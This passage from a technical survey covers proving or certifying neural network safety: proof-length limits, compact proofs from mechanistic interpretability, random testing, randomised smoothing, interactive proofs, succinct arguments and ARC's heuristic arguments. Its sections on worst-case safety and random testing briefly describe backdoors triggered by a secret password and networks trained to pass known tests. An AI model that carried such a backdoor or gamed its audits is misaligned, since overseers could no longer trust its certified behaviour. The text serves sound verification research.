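The same applies to a general method for certifying transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal built transformers that read the description of a constant-depth threshold circuit, followed by an input, and compute the circuit's output on that input. If we fix the description and let the n input bits vary, the transformer outputs 1 on some input if and only if the circuit does. A proof system that slightly beat exhaustive search on all such transformers would therefore also slightly beat it on all constant-depth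 threshold circuits. A certificate for one transformer, or for a family with helpful structure, has no such consequence.

### The price of an easy certificate

Another approach is to use only networks whose structure makes certification easy. In an input-convex network, each unit computes the maximum of a few weighted sums, and only the weights on the original inputs may be negative, so the output is a convex function of the inputs. The cut network is input-convex.

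Lower bounds on the output of such a network always have short certificates if linear inequalities describe the input region. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, write the network as a linear program with one variable per unit and require each variable to be at least as large as each of its unit's weighted sums. The units' true values satisfy these constraints. In any other solution for the same input, every variable is at least its unit's true value, because raising one unit never lowers a later one. The smallest output in the linear program is therefore the true minimum, and a list of multipliers, one for each constraint, proves it.

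For example, suppose x₁ is at least x₃ + 0.5 in the triangle network. Three of its units are at least x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and the other three are at least 0. Adding these bounds shows, without a case split, that the output is at least 2(x₁ − x₃), which is at least 1. Proving upper bounds is no easier than before, since it is already coNP-complete for cut networks.

Restricting a network in this way can make it enormous. Hertrich and Loho consider a network that receives a weight for every edge of a complete graph on n vertices and outputs the largest total weight of a matching, which is a set of edges that share no vertices. If an input-convex network could do this with s units, each taking the maximum of two sums, then a linear program with 2s inequalities would describe the matching problem. Thomas Rothvoß proved that every such linear program needs at least 2^(cn) inequalities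 for some constant c > 0 once n is large. The network must therefore also be exponentially large, although an algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 solves the problem in polynomial time.

Similar bounds apply to the travelling salesperson problem and to finding the largest cut when the network receives the edge weights as inputs. Allowing approximate answers helps only if the allowed error is large. A network whose answer may exceed the true value by a factor of up to 1 + ε still needs 2^(Ω(min(n, 1/ε))) units, so its size is still exponential in n when ε = 1/n.

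Nobody knows whether an ordinary network could compute matchings with far fewer units. Hertrich and Loho proved that every network made of such maximum units is the difference g − h of two input-convex networks of the same size. To bound g − h from below, we must bound g from below and h from above at the same inputs, and upper bounds on convex networks are hard to prove. Subtraction therefore removes the easy certificate, but nobody has proved that it makes the network much smaller for any function. On inputs of zeros and ones, ordinary networks of polynomial size can compute everything that a polynomial-time program can, although such networks are usually very sensitive to changes in single bits.

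### One proof for many networks

Some claims about whole classes of networks have short proofs. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, preprint, October 2026) studies networks meant to output the largest of n numbers. Earlier work had shown that if every weight is a whole number, K hidden layers are enough only when n is at most 2^K. Two hidden layers can therefore handle four numbers but not five. This limit applies even when the constants that units add to their sums are fractions.

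For each fixed K, Myrisiotis gives a constant-depth threshold computation that takes any such network with too many inputs and returns an input that the network gets wrong. So for each number of inputs and each description length, a single polynomial-size proof shows that all such networks, of which there can be exponentially many, make a mistake. The proofs use a standard system for logical formulas with quantifiers. The result extends to fractional weights if some fixed prime number divides none of their denominators. It does not extend to arbitrary fractions, because two hidden layers are then enough for any n. The preprint gives no lower bound on proof length.

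Myrisiotis also gives short certificates for networks that do compute the maximum. The standard network compares numbers in pairs, then compares the winners, and so on. Each comparison uses three ReLU units:

max(a, b) = max(0, b − a) + max(0, a) − max(0, −a).

A network that finds the maximum of 1,024 numbers by comparing them in pairs uses 1,023 comparisons in ten hidden layers. The certificate labels each comparison with the set of inputs whose maximum it should produce. The checker confirms that every comparison has the right weights, that its label combines the labels of the two values it compares, and that the last label contains every input. These checks prove that the network is correct on all real-valued inputs. The labels must come with the network because the method does not recover them from arbitrary weights.

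## Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Myrisiotis's certificate for a maximum network is short because it labels each comparison with its purpose. Trained networks come without such labels, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by working out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it has learned. For the cut network, a three-line proof replaces a tree with at least n!/2 leaves, which suggests how much this knowledge could shorten proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing the algorithm also shortens proofs about trained transformers.

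### From an explanation to a bound

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a program C that reads a network's weights and outputs a number b. The second is a mathematical proof, written once, that for every network with the given architecture, b is at most that network's true accuracy. Running C on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b.

The explanation determines how C works. For example, if researchers believe that one part of the network hardly affects the answer, C can save compute by using a worst-case bound for that part instead of calculating its effect on every input. If they are wrong, the result is still valid, but b will be low and may be zero.

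The written proof is short, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of steps the program C takes. A checker can rerun C, so proof length and checking time are almost the same here. Proof length does not include the work of finding the proof, which requires people to work out the network's algorithm and design C, although one program can serve every network that has learned the same algorithm.

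An explanation then has two scores, the compute needed to run C and the tightness of b. A program that always outputs 0 takes almost no compute, but its bound is trivial. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. A good explanation should give a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less compute.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest token in a sequence of four. The tokens are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units. Training used less than 2.5% of the possible sequences, and the transformers reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

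The head gives the four tokens weights that add up to 1. Raising a token by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4 relative to the others. If the largest token is 50, a 49 gets 29% as much weight and a 45 gets 0.2%. Each token then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers, mostly to the score of its own value. The network therefore finds the largest token by weighting it most heavily, and copies it to the output. The order of the tokens and a direct connection that bypasses the head matter very little.

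Checking every input means running the network on 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, and making the sequences one token longer multiplies that number by 64. With v possible tokens, sequences of length k and d numbers stored per token, the number of arithmetic operations grows like v^(k+1)·k·d. For v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32, this is 2^37, or about 1.4 × 10^11. The formula leaves out constant factors, and Gross and colleagues estimate the actual number of operations at 2^47, about 1.4 × 10^14.

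The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which have the same largest token, the same last token and at most one other value from the original. For (10, 50, 20, 30), they include (10, 50, 10, 30) and (20, 50, 20, 30). C only has to check combinations of three tokens, assuming the worst order for each. This takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than running every input, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

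C must use more of the explanation to avoid going through all combinations of three tokens. Small tokens get little weight, so C groups all tokens well below the maximum and assumes the most harmful behaviour of any token in the group. It counts the model as wrong on any sequence where another token is too close to the maximum. Further shortcuts simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token the head might attend to. The rows are almost identical, so a single list of 64 numbers describes most of the table.

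| Strategy | Growth in cost | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Combinations of three tokens | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Combinations of two tokens | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remaining error | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

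The last three strategies need about the same amount of computation here because v and d are small. In larger networks, the computation needed to handle the attention scores grows at a different rate for each strategy. All three still need computation that scales with v²d, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying step with less. They could see that the network copies tokens, but they found no explanation of how its weights do this that would shorten the proof.

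The strategies also depend on how C groups terms before minimising them. Suppose C must find the minimum of 100y + (z − 100y), where y lies between 0 and 1 and z is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 100 = −100, because the first term uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. C can instead split the second term into its average over z, ½ − 100y, and a remainder, z − ½. The average and the first term add up to ½, and the remainder is at least −½, so the bound is exactly 0. Without this trick, the certified accuracy in the third row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

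The savings are much larger for longer sequences. With 20 tokens, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, while the strategy based on three tokens takes 2^29. It certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Counting what remains unexplained

The last column of the table counts the numbers that a proof has to look up or compute because the explanation does not supply them. When C runs every input, the network could be any function that assigns 64 scores to each of the 64⁴ sequences, which gives 64⁵ = 2^30 unexplained dimensions. The strategy based on three tokens splits the network into three 64 × 64 tables and two 4 × 64 tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2^14.

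Across their 102 strategies, Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. This is only modest evidence that understanding shortens proofs, because a larger unexplained table necessarily takes longer to process. The comparison with running every input is more convincing, since it shows that a proof can take less computation and still keep most of the accuracy.

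Shorter proofs also gave weaker bounds overall, because they leave out more detail. This does not imply that more understanding makes the bounds worse. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the simplified description more closely, and the proofs for those networks were not longer than the others.

### How small errors add up

The network computes its table of attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main pattern from each and then had to bound what was left. In the network they studied most closely, the remaining error changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. A score rises by about 7 when a token rises by 1, so an error of this size rarely matters.

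To prove that the error is small, C can multiply the four leftover matrices and find the error from the product, but the shortcut was meant to avoid that multiplication. If C bounds each matrix separately, its bound has to allow for every matrix amplifying the errors of the previous one as much as possible. The table compares several methods. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

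| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent difference between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the error | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three, then bound the effect of the fourth | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

With an error bound of 97, C cannot prove that the head attends more to the larger of two tokens unless they are at least about 14 apart. The last bound is useless because tokens differ by at most 63. The actual error is the same in every row, and only the work C does to bound it changes.

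Proof length therefore becomes a problem again when an explanation is only approximate. If the explanation accounts for the main pattern but not for how the errors cancel, C must either compute the errors in detail or accept a much weaker bound. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that these particular errors mostly cancel.

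### Modular addition and group operations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with a layer of 512 ReLU units, which the networks in the first experiment lacked. These transformers add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had checked the effect of the ReLU layer only by running the network on every input.

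Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59, then

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each ReLU unit contributes something like one rectangle under the curve, and their sum approximates the integral. The networks use several values of k, and each has its own group of units.

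This explanation lets a program bound the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Running every pair takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 steps, or 228 million, because the network stores 128 numbers per token. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, about 65,000, plus the number of inputs. For the network studied in detail, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on k, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it assumes the curve is at its steepest everywhere and ignores cancellation between rectangles that are too wide and too narrow. The bound applies to the output of the ReLU layer, so it does not by itself certify that the network's final answers are correct.

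The integral applied to more than one network. Of 151 networks with different random starting points, 100 matched the expected pattern of frequencies in every unit. The integral was a close approximation for most values of k in these networks, and the median error bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that does not use the explanation.

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that proposed incompatible but seemingly valid mechanisms for networks trained on group operations. A group operation combines two elements of a finite set to give a third, as when one rearrangement of five objects follows another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned an older explanation and a new one into programs that bound a network's accuracy.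 In one example, the program based on the new explanation certified 100% accuracy, while the program based on the older one certified 0%.

The new program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The symmetry of this network guarantees that the correct answer scores highest by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to find the margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs on which this difference is smaller than the margin. This method gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. A bound of 0% shows that the explanation has not yet yielded a proof, but it does not prove the explanation false, because a better program might derive a higher bound from it.

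### Attempts on language models

People wrote the proofs for all these networks by hand, which is impractical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations in many layers of a model with a single list of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and bounds the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's description:

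error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can amplify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 20 layers is more than 10,000.

Interactions between features are one source of new error. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU unit, the output is max(0, 1) = 1, but applying the ReLU to each separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total contribution to a unit on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per unit raised this to 60% with almost no increase in its error, and to 80% when its error was allowed to rise by about 20%. The method gives a useful bound for a single layer of such units, but not for the whole model.

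Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how closely such descriptions match a language model in the worst case. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and took a continuous region containing the resulting activations. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they bounded the largest difference in this region between each layer and its simplified description. Attacks gave a lower limit on this difference, and a verifier gave an upper limit. Both limits rose in the later layers, so loose verification does not fully explain the poor match there. The verifier could not follow the region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region at each layer.

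Retraining reduced the verified upper limit for one layer's description by about 90% and left fewer features active at a time. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. The description may not be the only cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certifying claims about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight, for all small changes to one input.

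### Whether a good enough explanation exists

These results can be read in two ways. The more hopeful reading is that weak bounds reflect gaps in current knowledge that better tools can close. Gross and colleagues take this view when they describe the difficulties in their proofs as difficulties in understanding networks. The results on small networks support them, because a closer explanation gave a tighter bound. Also, most feature descriptions of language models come from training that rewards a good match on ordinary text. Training for something closer to what a proof needs led to large improvements in both Ladner and Althoff's work and the crosscoder experiments.

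On the other reading, many real models may have no explanation that is both short and accurate enough. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so no explanation could lead to one. Nobody knows whether trained language models are among these networks, and failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists.

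So far, the evidence that knowing how a network works allows shorter proofs comes from one-layer networks trained on tasks with a simple mathematical answer. No comparable proof exists for a whole language model. Some researchers would use heuristic arguments that treat unexplained errors as if they were random instead of assuming the worst case, but these arguments lack the guarantee that a proof gives.

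### From average accuracy to worst-case safety

The accuracy bounds are certain, but they concern an average over all sequences. A certified accuracy of 95.3% on the four-token task allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, although the networks give only about 13,000 on average. A backdoor that responds to a single sequence would lower the accuracy by just one part in 16.8 million.

The same kind of program could in principle certify a safety property. It would score each input 1 if the network's output is permitted and 0 if not, instead of counting correct answers. The network is safe exactly when the average score is 1. Since one bad sequence lowers the average by 1/64⁴, any lower bound above 1 − 1/64⁴ would prove the network safe, but a bound of 99.9% would not.

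C divides the inputs into groups and bounds each one, so Gross and colleagues can recalculate the guarantee for any distribution of inputs. If an attacker chooses the input, only the weakest group matters, and one group without a proof leaves the whole property unproved. For four-token inputs, a program could directly test the 787,000 sequences that the proof doesn't cover. For 20-token inputs, a certified accuracy of 88.4% leaves about 1.5 × 10^35 sequences uncovered, far too many to test.

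A worst-case proof would therefore need an explanation that also covers the exceptions, including mechanisms that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The unexplained error would have to stay below the safety margin on every input, and the proof would have to account for rounding, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. If a network makes even one mistake, it is impossible to prove that it always outputs the largest token, but a weaker claim may still be provable, such as that its answer is never more than 5 away from the correct one.

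## Short certificates that give up certainty

Interpretability researchers could shorten their proofs by treating unexplained errors as random, but the result would no longer be a proof. Several other methods can give short certificates even for networks that probably have no short proof. Each gives up something a proof provides, whether coverage of every input, a guarantee about the network itself, or protection against a cheater with unlimited computing power.

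### Random testing

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs. It passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN). At p = 3/N this is about 5%. So if the network passes all N tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/N.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
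| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |

If one test fails, the last requirement rises to about 4.7 billion tests. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional tests than showing a lower failure rate. Cutting the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to one in a million raises the number of tests from 3 billion to 13.8 billion.

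These numbers don't depend on the network's size or number of inputs. Certifying a circuit with n inputs exactly from examples can take all 2^n of them, whereas bounding its failure rate takes 3/p tests for every n.

The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose each test has a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing a certain kind of input, but that kind makes up a hundredth of the inputs in use. A network that always fails on it could pass three billion tests and still fail once in every hundred uses. The risk is greater when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a backdoor responds to a 128-bit password, the chance that three billion random inputs include the password is about 10^(−29), but an attacker who knows it can trigger the backdoor every time. The tester must also draw the inputs after the supplier has fixed the weights, because otherwise the supplier could train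 the network to pass those tests.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random tests to prove something about every input near a given one, but the proof applies to a smoothed classifier g rather than the original classifier f. To classify an input x, the operator many times adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and runs f on the result. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often.

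Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f returns one class with probability p > ½ under this noise, g keeps that class for every input within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, which returns the class on one side and another class on the other. For the noise to stay on the right side with probability p, x must be exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. A shorter move leaves x on the right side, where the probability is still above ½. For any other classifier with the same p, the probability falls no faster.

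With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is about 1.16. The certifier has to estimate p from random runs. If all N runs return the same class, the 3/N rule lets the certifier conclude only that p is at least about 1 − 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs, that bound is 0.997 and the certified distance is 1.37. For 100,000 runs, the distance is 2.0.

The method avoids the hardness of verification because averaging removes sharp exceptions. If f is wrong only at one isolated point, the noise almost never hits that point, so the error doesn't affect g. This means g can be provably robust around an image even when f has a counterexample right next to it. The certificate applies only to g, and anyone who deploys g must run f many times for each answer and accept a small chance that the sample gives the wrong class.

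*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes smoothing as the dominant standard among certification methods, but reviews results that limit it in high dimensions. The certified distance is a straight-line distance, and changing each of d pixel values by up to ε can move the image by ε√d. For a colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a distance of 1.16 allows a change of 0.003 in every pixel value, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

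Adding more noise is a poor remedy. Certifying a change of eight brightness levels per pixel with p = 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation about 5.2 times the difference between black and white, and few classifiers could recognise anything under such noise. Blum and others proved more generally that certifying high-dimensional images takes noise so strong that the classifier becomes trivial.

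Other kinds of noise do not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a wide class of distributions that treat each coordinate independently, the certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best noise in a family that generalises it. A result by Wu and others, cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), also limits the certifiable straight-line distance. For Gaussian noise, it implies that this distance is at most about 5/√d of the noise's typical length, or 1.3% for the photograph.

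### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can establish that the original network is safe on every input. A prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a checker that runs in polynomial time and picks its questions at random. Every true coNP claim has such a proof, and the claim that a ReLU network is safe is in coNP.

Because deciding safety is in coNP, we can translate the network into a formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when a counterexample exists. The prover must show that the number of satisfying assignments is 0. The formula first becomes a polynomial P: "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. P is 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all others, so its sum over all 2^n assignments counts the satisfying ones. The arithmetic is modulo a prime q larger than 2^n. The prover and the checker then follow the sum-check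 protocol:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable and claims that it is the sum of P(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂ to xₙ. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The checker picks a random number r₁ below q. The prover must now show that the sum of P(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is s₁(r₁), a claim with one variable fewer.
3. They repeat these steps for x₂ to xₙ.
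4. The checker computes P(r₁, …, rₙ) and compares it with the last value the prover claimed.

For the unsatisfiable formula "x and y and not x", P = xy(1 − x). The prover sends s₁(X) = X(1 − X), and s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 as required. If the checker picks r₁ = 5, the new total is s₁(5) = −20. The prover then sends s₂(Y) = −20Y, which passes because s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −20. If the checker picks r₂ = 3, the prover's claim is s₂(3) = −60, which the checker confirms by computing P(5, 3) = 5 · 3 · (−4) = −60.

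Suppose that the formula is "x and y", which one assignment satisfies, and a dishonest prover claims a total of 0. The true first polynomial is X, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2X − 1. The two polynomials agree only at X = 1. Unless the checker picks 1, the prover must defend another false claim, and the checker can test the last claim without help. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the chance that a false claim survives is at most about 3 × 10^(−26), however powerful the prover is.

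The checker runs in polynomial time, but the obvious way for the prover to compute the first polynomial is to add up 2^99 terms for each of its values. The protocol therefore makes the proof fast to check without making it fast to find. The record of the exchange also can't serve as a certificate for other people, because a prover who knew the random numbers in advance could choose false polynomials that agree with the true ones at those points. The record convinces only someone who trusts that the checker's choices were random. This is why short interactive proofs do not imply NP = coNP.

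Interactive proofs of this kind also exist for some harder properties, including the absence of backdoor triggers and safety under weight faults. Checking these properties is in PSPACE, and Adi Shamir proved that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

### Randomly checkable proofs in one message

The protocol of about 2^(n/2) symbols that Carmosino and colleagues cited needs only one message, a proof of how many inputs make a circuit output 1. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, proved that it works for every circuit with n input bits, a bounded number of inputs per gate, and depth that grows more slowly than n. The proof's length and checking time are both 2^(n/2) times a polynomial in n. The checker tosses a number of coins proportional to n. It always accepts a correct proof and accepts a wrong count with probability at most 1 divided by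 a polynomial in n.

We split the input bits into two halves. For each setting of the first half, we count the settings of the second half that make the circuit output 1, which gives 2^(n/2) counts. A single polynomial Q has these counts as its values at agreed points, and the prover sends Q's coefficients. The checker computes the correct value of Q at one random point, which takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations of the circuit's polynomial. If the prover's polynomial has the same value there, it is almost certainly correct, and the checker reads off the counts and adds them up.

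ReLU networks and transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision translate into circuits of low enough depth. A network with five 8-bit inputs has n = 40, so the proof has roughly a million symbols, compared with about 10^12 input combinations to test. These figures leave out the polynomial factors. For a 784-pixel image with 8 bits per pixel, the proof length is about 2^3136.

The random coins are essential. If a checker without random numbers could confirm certificates of this length for all constant-depth threshold circuits, then TC0 would not contain NEXP, by Williams's other theorem. Trying every outcome of the coin tosses removes the randomness, but takes about 2^(n/2) × 2^(n/2) = 2^n steps, which is no better than exhaustive search.

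Allowing more messages shortens the proof. With c rounds, Williams's protocol needs about 2^(n/(c+1)) symbols, so for 40 bits, five rounds cut the proof from a million symbols to about a hundred, again before polynomial factors. Improving the one-message version is harder. *Improved Merlin-Arthur Protocols for Central Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity* (Akmal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduced the exponent slightly for formulas with clauses of fixed width, and showed that Williams's algebraic method alone could not have achieved this. The algorithms that refuted ETH now do better on those formulas without random checking, but nobody has extended them to all circuits of low depth.

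A single certificate could serve every safety claim of a given size if small circuits could compute the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that is as hard to compute as the number of satisfying assignments of a formula. The prover would send these circuits, and the checker would test them by comparing their answers for large matrices with those for smaller ones. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) builds on this older argument and shows that translating from formulas increases the number of variables by only a constant factor. Most theorists doubt that such circuits exist.

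### Succinct arguments

A succinct argument uses cryptography to compress a long proof into a short certificate. As *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains, the certificate's size and checking time must grow more slowly than the computation it covers. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed the basic method in the 1990s. The prover first rewrites the long proof in a redundant format, in which any mistake spoils a large share of the entries. A hash function then combines the entries in pairs, and repeats this on the results until a single short string remains. That string determines which entries the prover must reveal. The certificate consists of those entries and the hashes that tie them to the string.

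For a proof with 10^18 entries, each revealed entry needs about 60 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 2 kB. Three hundred entries would take less than a megabyte.

Certificates for false claims exist, but finding one should take more computing power than anybody has. A cheater can keep changing a false proof until the hash function happens to select only entries that look correct, so designers choose parameters that make this take, for example, 2^128 attempts. If NP ≠ coNP, any such system that gives every safe network a short certificate must also allow false certificates for some unsafe networks. Otherwise it would be an ordinary proof system with polynomial-size certificates.

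Someone must still produce the long proof before compressing it. For the complete cut network with 20 inputs, a compressed tree of case splits would be easy to store and check, but the prover would first have to work through at least 1.2 × 10^18 leaves.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to local robustness. Its system, PANDA, is meant for suppliers who want to keep their weights secret. The supplier runs the verifier CROWN, commits cryptographically to the weights and every intermediate bound, and proves that each step is correct. For a ReLU unit, the proof only needs to check the upper bounding line at the two ends of the unit's range and confirm that the lower one passes through zero with an allowed slope.

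On a digit classifier with 2.9 million weights, PANDA took 226 seconds to produce a certificate for one image. The certificate was 17 MB, and checking it took 9.6 seconds. CROWN needs only 0.44 seconds, so someone who had the weights could repeat the verification faster than they could check the certificate. The weights would also take up less space than the certificate, about 12 MB at 32 bits each. The certificate's benefit here is secrecy, because CROWN's proofs were already short. The tested version did not completely hide the weights, because Zhong and colleagues used simpler variants of the protocols. They estimated that full secrecy would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

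PANDA also cannot certify a safe network when CROWN's bounds are too loose. In most tests, it rounds numbers to 14 bits. It certified every case that CROWN had certified, but applying the rounded results to the original network requires an assumption that Zhong and colleagues tested but did not prove. They report that another system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously but is slower and produces much larger certificates.

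When the person requesting the check also has data to keep secret, the two sides can compute the bounds jointly. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, do this in 0.1 to 200 seconds without revealing the model or the data. Their method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and Zhong and colleagues point out that it produces nothing that outsiders can check.

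### Correctly run or safe

Most succinct arguments for neural networks prove that a particular model produced a particular output, not that the model is safe. This is useful to customers of a cloud service, who cannot otherwise tell whether the provider used the model they paid for. It is also much easier to prove than safety, because the long proof is just a record of one run.

*ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 and 12 seconds to check the proof. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses sum-check and table lookups to prove whole replies, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and spreading the proving over many machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM,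 which took 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof for a model with seven billion weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary serving.

A proof that a model ran correctly is equally valid whether the model gave dangerous instructions or a harmless answer. Such a proof also covers only the input from that run, whereas PANDA's certificate covers infinitely many inputs around one image.

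Proofs of correct runs can still support a safety claim when combined with random testing. *zkLLMPoT* describes proofs that a secret model achieves a stated score on a public list of test sequences. If the supplier commits to the weights first and an auditor then draws N random tests, such a proof could show that the model passed them all, and the 3/N bound would follow. The auditor would not need to see the weights or rerun the tests, but the bound would still not apply to inputs that someone chooses deliberately.

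### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, wants to use a network's weights to estimate its risk of failure without requiring a proof. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from the observation that mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless they know of a connection.

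The paper illustrates the idea by estimating how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. If each input of an "and" gate is 1 half the time, the first estimate is that the gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If both inputs come from the same wire, the true answer is half the time, and adding this fact to the argument corrects the estimate. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can therefore need revision when new information arrives, but it avoids the worst-case sums that weaken compact proofs.

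ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could help with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, but finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18. But if one hidden trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as 10^(−6), a trillion times the estimate.

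### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments are useful only if networks behave as they do for reasons that someone could state. ARC formulated a precise version of this assumption as a conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output.

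Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. This is a safety property. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts;
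- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A random circuit here has, for example, n² layers of n gates each. Every gate applies a randomly chosen reversible three-bit operation, one of 8! possibilities, to three randomly assigned wires.

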